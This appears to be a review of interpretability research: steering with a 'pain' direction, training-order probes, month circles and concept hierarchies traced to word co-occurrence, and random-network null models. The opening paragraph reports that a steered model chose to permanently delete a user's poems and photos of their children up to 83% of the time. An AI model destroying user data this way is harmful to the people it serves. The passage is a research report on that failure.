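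Tagliabue and colleagues offered a 32-billion-weight model two buttons, one that permanently deletes the user's poems and photos of their children and one that does nothing. The model never chose deletion when no direction was added. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction added, and 13% of the time with random directions of the same size. When the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photos 83% of the time under the pain direction and 10% under a direction for sadness. The model had received extra training to stop it from answering that it has no feelings, and the effect appeared only when the pain direction was added within a narrow range of strengths.

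According to the paper, pain in humans and animals disrupts normal behaviour and motivates attempts to make it stop. Adding the pain direction to the model produced only the disruption. When the model could choose between a button that would relieve pain and one that did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time with the direction added and 86% without it. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, which looks more like confusion than preference.

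Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction may correspond to passive coping, as in animals that give up trying to escape. That could be right, but if seeking relief would have counted as active coping and not seeking it counts as passive coping, the experiment could hardly have produced evidence against pain. They list overloaded decision-making as another possibility and call for a dedicated test of the two kinds of coping.

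In 24 of 25 models, removing the direction did not change how the model responded to hostile users, which suggests that those models don't rely on it. But the models had shown no distress to begin with, so removal had little to change. Removal is still the only way to test whether a model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because adding the direction shows only what it can do at an artificial strength.

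### The order of training

A simpler explanation can also involve something other than word associations, such as when the model learned about a name. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, decoded this from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, so that nothing from earlier training could help, and split them into six groups. They then trained the model on questions and answers about one group after another. After training, the average activations for the six groups lay along one direction, in the order of training. A probe could tell names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, on names it had not been fitted to. When the researchers mixed all the groups together from the start, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

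Drori, in the blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, reports being surprised by the finding in its title, even after coming to think that models linearly represent everything. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Drori trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation at a token, the logit that the model had given that same token one step earlier. The R-squared was above 0.6 in nearly all layers in the second half of the model. The activations therefore contain information about how well the model has just predicted the text. If the model predicts recently learned material better, a probe for training order might simply be detecting accuracy.

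Drori's post does not test this, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues report experiments that come close. Using a model trained in two stages, they sorted names into bins by some measure, such as how confident the model's predictions were. They then discarded names until every bin held equal numbers from the early and late stages, and trained a new probe on the remaining names. For comparison, they trained another probe after discarding the same number of names at random. If the measure explained the result, balancing it should have lowered the new probe's accuracy towards 50%.

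Prediction accuracy seems to explain part of the result, probably a small part. Balancing seven properties of the logits together made a clear difference at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing a set of measures that included the likelihood of the preceding tokens, the closest match to Drori's quantity, had almost no effect at most positions. Balancing measures based on sampled continuations of the text lowered the result by several percentage points at most positions.

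These tests don't rule out Drori's idea. Balancing in bins is approximate, and the researchers themselves suggest that the training-order direction may reflect some form of confidence. The direction that separates names the model has seen from names it has never seen also puts the six groups in order, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moves that group further towards the "recent" end. Both results would make sense if the direction partly measured how well the model had learned a name. A more direct test would be to subtract from the activations everything that predicts Drori's logit, then retrain the training-order probe. Neither Drori nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues report doing this.

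## Months in a circle and concepts in a tree

Researchers also study the shape that a family of related words makes inside a language model. Two such shapes attracted attention in 2024. In one, days and months lie in order around a circle. In the other, general and specific concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", are at right angles. Later work traced much of both shapes to how often words appear near each other, the same source Barenholtz proposed for Llama-2's maps and dates. A separate objection to the right-angle finding was that in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly everything is at right angles to everything else.

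### How the two findings were announced

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned a common assumption that language models represent each concept along a single line. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. "Strikingly", they write, some of the plots were circles. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle, and in Mistral the days and months did.

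The exploratory search produced 1,000 groups for GPT-2, and the researchers first picked out the three circles by eye. They then scored every group on how hard its shape was to split into simpler parts, and the circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Earlier researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic, so a circle was a known possibility. But Engels and colleagues did not say how likely they had thought a circle was, or whether a simpler system would also show one.

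Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, started from a theory. They worked with a model's unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies its final activation by that token's vector. From the vectors for many animal words they estimated a single vector for "animal", and from the mammal words one for "mammal". Their theory implies that

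animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. A result of zero means a right angle. The step from "animal" to "mammal" would then add detail without making the word any more or less of an animal. They also concluded that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions.

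They reported "a remarkably simple structure" and tested it on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. The paper won first prize at a 2024 interpretability workshop.

### Why word counts put the months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words *i* and *j* occur within a few words of each other, as a share of all such pairs, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word *i*. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

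Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 for unrelated words, approaches 2 for words that nearly always keep company, and is −2 for words that never meet.

This matrix largely determines static word embeddings. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Word2Vec approximately learns the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. Each one supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For a family of words such as the months, and with enough coordinates, the eigenvectors of the family's own block of *M* also give its principal components, the directions in which the words are most spread out. Researchers usually plot these directions.

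Now assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February get the same value as November and December. Call that value C(*d*) for months *d* apart, counting around the year. Take a wave that completes *k* cycles a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) at month *j*, and multiply it by the matrix. The result at month *i* is a sum over the twelve possible steps *d* from that month:

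Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12)

The rule cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b splits this into two parts:

cos(2πki/12) · Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) · Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/12)

The second sum is zero, because C is the same for a step forwards as for a step backwards while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times a constant:

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine wave is one too, with the same eigenvalue. Plotting a cosine against a sine of the same frequency gives a circle.

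C determines which circle comes first. If neighbouring months co-occur most, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, because it barely changes between neighbours, so the largest terms in the sum add up. Faster waves change sign over short intervals, so their terms partly cancel.

In an invented example, C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, so it is 1/2 for neighbouring months and 1/64 for months half a year apart. Neighbouring months then co-occur 1.67 times as often as unrelated words would, and opposite months 1.02 times as often.

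| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the spread among months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | none (equal for every month) |
| 1 | 1.98, twice | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98, twice | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61, twice | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42, twice | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36, twice | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The first two components place the twelve months 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.58. Adding the third component makes the ring rise and fall twice, like the edge of a saddle. Both shapes can arise without calendar arithmetic or a neural network.

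Karkada and colleagues found a similar pattern in English Wikipedia, where co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. They fitted the curve to the counts, calculated the shape it implies, and found that it closely matched both static embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights. They had to leave out "May" when calculating the components for the static embeddings because it is also a verb. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute size.

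In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the month analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval alone accounted for the entries between months with an R-squared of 0.87. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

This settles where the circle comes from in static embeddings, but it is less conclusive for a language model. The mathematics applies whenever the similarity of two months depends only on the interval between them, whatever made them similar, so a model that had learned the calendar in some other way would also have a circle. Seeing a circle is therefore weak evidence about how the model learned the calendar, although the mathematics does make the circle unsurprising.

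### A circle that survives without its cause

Karkada and colleagues then erased the information about which months co-occur and recalculated the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, even though the paper's derivation seems to imply that they wouldn't.

Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the actual change was milder. They set every month-to-month entry of the matrix to 0, the value for unrelated words. Deleting the sentences would have pushed those entries towards −2 and also removed other words' co-occurrences. Still, with the entries at 0, the derivation above no longer predicts a circle.

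Their explanation is that the months are only a few of the words that depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose each word *i* has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time *t* is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where *g* is a bump that peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. The circular pattern then runs through the whole seasonal vocabulary. Its eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so blanking the 144 entries among twelve months hardly disturbs them.

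The circle also depends on the number of coordinates. An embedding with one coordinate for each of the 25,000 vocabulary words could reproduce the blanked entries exactly, and the months would no longer form a circle. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 coordinates, so the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns, and "January" ends up near "February" because both appear near the same winter words.

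This explanation passed a test it could have failed. The circle appeared in a small matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month-to-month entries still blank. It did not appear when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The result also shows that the rival word-association hypothesis needs a broader statement. Someone who had written it down as "months that are close together appear together" would have wrongly predicted that the circle would vanish. The broader version, in which the season affects which words thousands of other words appear with, also conflicts less with the idea of a model of the world than it first seems to, because the hidden variable is a real feature of the world that affects text.

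### From plants and animals to daisies and poppies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same method to hierarchies. They replace the interval between months with the number of steps between two words in WordNet's tree. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart, and "bird" and "fish" are two, by way of "animal". They assume that the normalised co-occurrence of two words is positive, depends only on this distance, and falls as the distance grows. Averaged over many pairs, real counts fit this well and decline roughly exponentially, though individual pairs scatter around the average.

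They then prove what form the eigenvectors take for a regular tree in which every general word branches into two narrower ones. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives all words the same sign and varies only with their level in the tree. Others contrast the two sides of a single fork, with positive numbers on one side and negative numbers on the other. The leading contrast at a high fork has an eigenvalue at least as large as the leading contrast at a lower one, so broad distinctions come before fine ones.

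In a tree of seven words, the broad contrast has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the decay curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia-style counts, 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance), the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of 2.71, while the bird-fish and flower-tree contrasts each have an eigenvalue of 1.80. The broad contrast has the larger eigenvalue because the three words on each side resemble one another and reinforce the pattern, whereas the bird-fish contrast has only one word on each side.

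To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They measured how much the leading components of the real vectors overlapped with those of the theory, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The overlap was well above that for shuffled words, both for Word2Vec-style embeddings and for the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

However, shuffling is a weak test for the language model. It shows that Gemma's vectors follow the tree, but the proof would apply to any vectors whose similarity falls with distance in the tree. Gemma could show the same order if it had learned from definitions that birds are animals. A stronger test would use families of words whose co-occurrence doesn't match their place in WordNet, and check which of the two Gemma's vectors follow.

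### Right angles by default

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a different objection to the work of Park and colleagues, one that does not involve language. They argue that right angles and simplices should be expected in a space with so many dimensions.

Two unrelated directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B will almost always be within a few degrees of perpendicular. If we rotate a *d*-dimensional space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.022 in 2,048. Park and colleagues also whitened the vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary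 is equally spread in every direction, which tends to push words further towards right angles.

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on cases where the theory shouldn't apply. They made up five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and they also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots looked much the same as those for animals. Simplices are even easier to get, since any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle.

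The 0.022 figure does not quite explain the right angles, though. The claim concerns the angle between "animal" and the difference "mammal − animal", and "animal" appears on both sides. If the two concept vectors were unrelated, the difference would point partly away from "animal", and the angle would be well over 90 degrees. The more important reason is that every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. Suppose all words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a concept's vector is the average over its list. If the animal list has *N* words, then

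animal · mammal = 1/N and animal · animal = 1/N

so animal · (mammal − animal) is exactly zero. This holds for any list and any part of it, however meaningless. (The worked example in the critique adds up the word vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the product −2 and not the zero it reports, but averaging repairs it.) If the lists shared no words, the first product would be zero. With 40 words on the general list and 10 on the specific one, the cosine would then be about −0.45.

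Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and described several from the paper's second version, which appeared in October 2024. When the researchers paired concepts with random parents, the cosines moved away from zero, so high dimension alone did not explain the right angles. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, so that a "concept" might consist of dog, sandwich and running, the right angles remained, which showed that shared words were enough to produce them.

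They then split the words used to estimate the vectors, so that a specific concept no longer shared its whole list with the general one. The right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, and this difference supports a connection with meaning. In effect, mammal words that weren't used to estimate the "animal" direction still lie about as far along it as animal words in general do.

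The critics had also plotted joy and sadness as if they were perpendicular, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. Park answered that the plot never used an estimated vector for joy, and that when one was used, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. That is ten times the typical size for random vectors, so joy and sadness are positively related in Gemma. One of the critics wrote in the same thread that the new shuffling controls were much better, but was still worried about what such a geometry means for steering a model from one emotion to its opposite.

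Co-occurrence can explain at least part of the effect that remains after the split. Nava and Wyart built vectors using only their fitted decay curve and ran the same measurement on them. As with Gemma, the angles were close to 90 degrees but not exact. But their comparison used random parents, which is the easier of Park's baselines to beat. They also estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so about half of a specific concept's words would fall in both samples, and some of the effect may still come from that overlap. They conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but "is not driven by" its function. Their results show only that the organisation can be explained without its function, which is a weaker claim.

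### Whether the model uses the circle

Explaining where a shape comes from doesn't establish whether the model computes with it. To study this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a model can have a circle of months without being able to do this arithmetic.

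In the two models that could do the task, the researchers found the circle in the activation at the day or month named in the question. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The models evidently read the day or month from the plane containing the circle.

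Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. But the intervention would have the same effect whether the model adds four months by turning a third of the way around the circle, which is a natural reading, or uses the position only to look up the month and does the sum elsewhere.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second possibility is right for Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does the sum with 28 neurons in one layer, and it uses the same neurons for ordinary addition. A circle representing the answer month appears only several layers later.

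Feucht and colleagues' most informative experiment separates the two accounts. In ordinary addition, 9 and 21 are different numbers, but on a circle of months both are September. The researchers copied part of the activation from month questions into plain addition problems. The model then wrote the full sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100), and it distinguished 9 from 21. Even for questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation often produced the correct sum, in this case 30.

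Engels and colleagues also asked whether the ring of weekdays represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay closer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday". They predicted the direction of this shift but not its size. If the ring worked like a clock for the whole week, each day would span 51 degrees, so its first and last hours would lie about 26 degrees either side of its centre. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, moved the activation by a similar amount.

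They also pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The model's predicted hour hardly changed. Pushing the activation equally far along a direction that lies outside the ring and separates late from early shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. A range for the expected shift, written down in 2024, would have immediately exposed the problem with the continuous reading.

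### Predictions and fits

Karkada and colleagues built their theory to explain the month circle, the curve of historical years and the readable coordinates of places. All three were already known, so they are accommodated results. The theory also implies that plotting any two components for the years against each other should give Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two waves of different frequencies trace together. These curves appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks around the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the rule that only the interval between years matters. It also gives the rate at which a probe's error in dating a year should fall as the probe receives more components, and the measured errors fell at about that rate. Both tests used static embeddings, where the theory was already well supported, so they add little about language models.

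Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries and applied it to the chords in 371 Bach chorales, where it reproduces the circle of fifths, an arrangement musicians have long known. They also compared the theory with the activations of a small model of chord sequences, but they took the similarities they fed into the theory from that same model, so the good match tests only the symmetry. Their results for stars and other celestial objects are a better test of the theory. Earlier researchers had reported that language models place these objects on a sphere. The extended theory implies finer wave patterns over that sphere, in a definite order, and Storan and colleagues found them in five of the seven models they examined.

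Nava and Wyart sought to explain the right angles, which were already known, and predicted the order from broad to fine distinctions, which they could check in a language model. Golechha and colleagues correctly expected nonsense categories and random vectors to give the same pictures as animals.

The 2025 conference version of Park and colleagues' paper no longer has the phrase "remarkably simple". In one sense they had done best, because they derived the right angles before measuring them. But shared word lists made right angles nearly certain whether or not the theory was true, so the original measurement could hardly have counted against it. The first test that could have counted against the theory came four months after the announcement, when the word lists were split.

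## Readable features in untrained networks

Golechha and colleagues replaced a model's word vectors with random ones and got similar pictures. Researchers can run the same check on a whole network by giving it random weights and repeating the analysis. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything the analysis finds in it must come from the input, the network's design or the analysis itself. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced impressive results on such networks.

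### Saliency maps that look like edge detectors

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared several kinds of saliency map before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks. They reasoned that if a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

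Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back through the network and discards negative values, stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues call this result surprising. They also noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that involves no network. An edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird, so the outline may not explain why the network answered "bird", even though it seems to.

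For some methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated Gradients, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, still showed the bird after many layers were randomised, because the bird is visible in the pixel values. The ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar if the comparison ignored sign, meaning whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. When the comparison included sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

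Later work suggests that the failures depend partly on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from a random network's. Most ordinary photographs have one main object, so a map probably has little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

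### Random labels for a probe

A probe adds a complication because the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes identified a word's part of speech about 97% of the time. A probe might do this by reading the part of speech from the activation, or by identifying the word and applying the label that word usually had in training.

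Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

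A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which tests how well a probe can memorise random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe far better at memorising random labels.

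Critics accepted the need for controls but questioned Hewitt and Liang's control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike real language because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74% on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a high control score must be due to the probe alone. If an activation identifies its word, it already contains the information needed to predict that word's random label.

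Researchers still use control tasks, usually adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model when copied into a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

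### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Sparse autoencoders seemed less prone to this problem because they are trained without labels for the features they should find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used five versions each of Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights.

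| Version | Input vector for each token | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Random, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Fully random | random, matched in the same way | random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | as before training began | as before training began |
| Noise control | new random vector each time the token occurs | trained |

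The researchers trained new autoencoders on each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, processed texts on which a direction was active and generated a label for it. The model then received texts with some tokens marked and used the label to classify whether the marks showed where the direction was active. The researchers scored these classifications by AUC.

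The trained and random networks got similar label scores, and both were far from the noise control, which Heap and colleagues had expected to score at chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed both networks' activations with broadly similar accuracy. A deliberately tiny autoencoder reconstructed activations much less accurately, yet its labels scored about as well.

The sample features largely explain why untrained networks can appear to have readable features. In the largest Pythia model before training, one direction was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics running shoes. Other directions in random networks responded to "papers", "tasks" or "small". A direction that is active on a single token is very easy to label, and an untrained network can still pass on which token it received.

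Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks would yield mostly simple features of this kind, so they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. A later analysis compared spread and label score for individual directions. In random networks, labels got worse as directions responded to more tokens. The trained network also had directions that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference hidden by the average score.

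### Replies and a new title

Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same point about single tokens. One would "strongly bet" that features from random networks were much worse than those from real language models, and blamed the evaluation method. Another quoted Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, from 2023, which had already reported features from a one-layer model with random weights. Many were single-token features, and the researchers could make little sense of some others.

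Anyone who knew that result could have predicted that random networks would do well on a test that rewards single-token features. No one in the thread made that prediction before the result, and the bet was about the features themselves, not the scores Heap and colleagues had measured.

The revised paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was accepted at a 2026 conference. The first version suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The revision says that autoencoders may well capture more in trained networks, but that a high average label score is not enough to show it. The experiments support this narrower claim much better.

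Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have sparse structure at all. The first is that the input vectors already have it. Suppose each input vector *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of *D* are the directions, and most entries of *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* produces

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

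The same few entries of *z* are active, and only the directions have changed, from *D* to *WD*. An autoencoder can look for the new directions in the same way as the old ones.

The second explanation is that random layers create sparsity. Heap and colleagues sent artificial sparse data and plain noise through a small random network. Before this step, the sparse data was much easier for autoencoders to reconstruct than the noise, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared in the network's outputs. Heap and colleagues do not decide between the explanations. Sparsity alone is unlikely to produce readable labels, because a direction also has to respond to the same words each time. The noise control removes that consistency, and its label scores were poor.

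Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. One baseline used fixed random directions. Another let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That still leaves room for learning, since such a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. The scores therefore don't show that learned directions are worthless, but they do show that severely restricting the learning barely changes the results of these tests.

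They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check the autoencoders' results against them. In the simplest setting, one common type of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variation but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them. Chanin later audited a standard set of autoencoder tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommended dropping two of them.

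Some measures do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of individual activation values. Its average score was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model with 4 billion weights and 0.61 for a random one. In the random network, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold. The paper attributes the random network's scoring above 0.5 to similarities between input vectors that persist through the random layers, which is consistent with the first explanation.

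### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge the people's emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the brain where activity seemed to track the task. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested, so false positives were to be expected.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The paper focuses more on effects that are large compared with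 chance but not with a random network.

It separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result changes with the data, the settings or the random seed, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the kind considered fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
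- *Mismatch between measure and claim.* For example, researchers show that a property is decodable and report that the network computes it.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem. In its example, two parts of a network, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off either part, the network still works, so the other part seems to do the job. Forcing either part to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both parts matter. Comparing the network with a random one would not have revealed this.

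Random networks help more with the mismatch between measure and claim. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on *B* null models and calculating

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

An invented example shows how much this can change. A researcher trains a probe to tell complaints from praise in product reviews. On 1,000 new reviews, half of each kind, it is right 78% of the time. The chance of guessing that many correctly is less than one in 10⁷⁰. The researcher then gives 20 copies of the network random weights and trains a probe on each. They average 75%, and one reaches 79%, so

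p = (1 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.095

The probe beats guessing by 28 percentage points, but it beats a probe trained on an untrained network by only 3. Words like "refund" and "broken" affect the activations even when the weights are random, and the probe learns from the labelled reviews how those effects relate to the labels.

The paper found something similar with real film reviews. Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

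### What each null model tests

Random weights are only one way to build a null model. The paper recommends that researchers state which null model they used, because each tests something different.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the network and its activations | whether the probe could score this well by fitting noise |
| Random weights | the network's design and the input | whether the score requires training |
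| Partly random weights | the trained weights everywhere else | whether the randomised part adds anything |
| Random rotation | distances and angles between activations | whether the finding depends on individual neurons |
| Early checkpoint | whatever the network had learned by then | whether the score appeared before the ability it is supposed to explain |

A probe can pass a shuffled-label control but fail a random-weights control. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia models on tasks that involve comparing numbers. With shuffled labels, the probes scored below 0.56, so they weren't just fitting noise. But with the real labels, they scored 0.86 to 0.89 even on untrained models. The probes had probably learned a value for each number from its token, and the paper does not conclude that the models represent the comparison.

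A random rotation of the activations cannot test a linear probe, because the probe's score cannot change. If *Q* is the rotation, the activations *A* become *AQ*, and the coefficients *QᵀW* give the same predictions as *W* did on *A*, with the same penalty on their size. A rotation does mix the values of individual neurons, so it is a sensible test of a claim like Gurnee and Tegmark's that a single neuron follows dates.

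Several recent studies use more than one comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) probes for information about who wrote a text and compares the results with those from shuffled labels, short sequences of letters and words, surface statistics such as text length, and the average of the input vectors.

One random network is rarely enough for a baseline, because random networks differ from each other. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured how well small language models match recordings of human brains. On one benchmark, models trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. Only the difference from the code models remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the study used at most three random networks, so its comparison with them was very imprecise.

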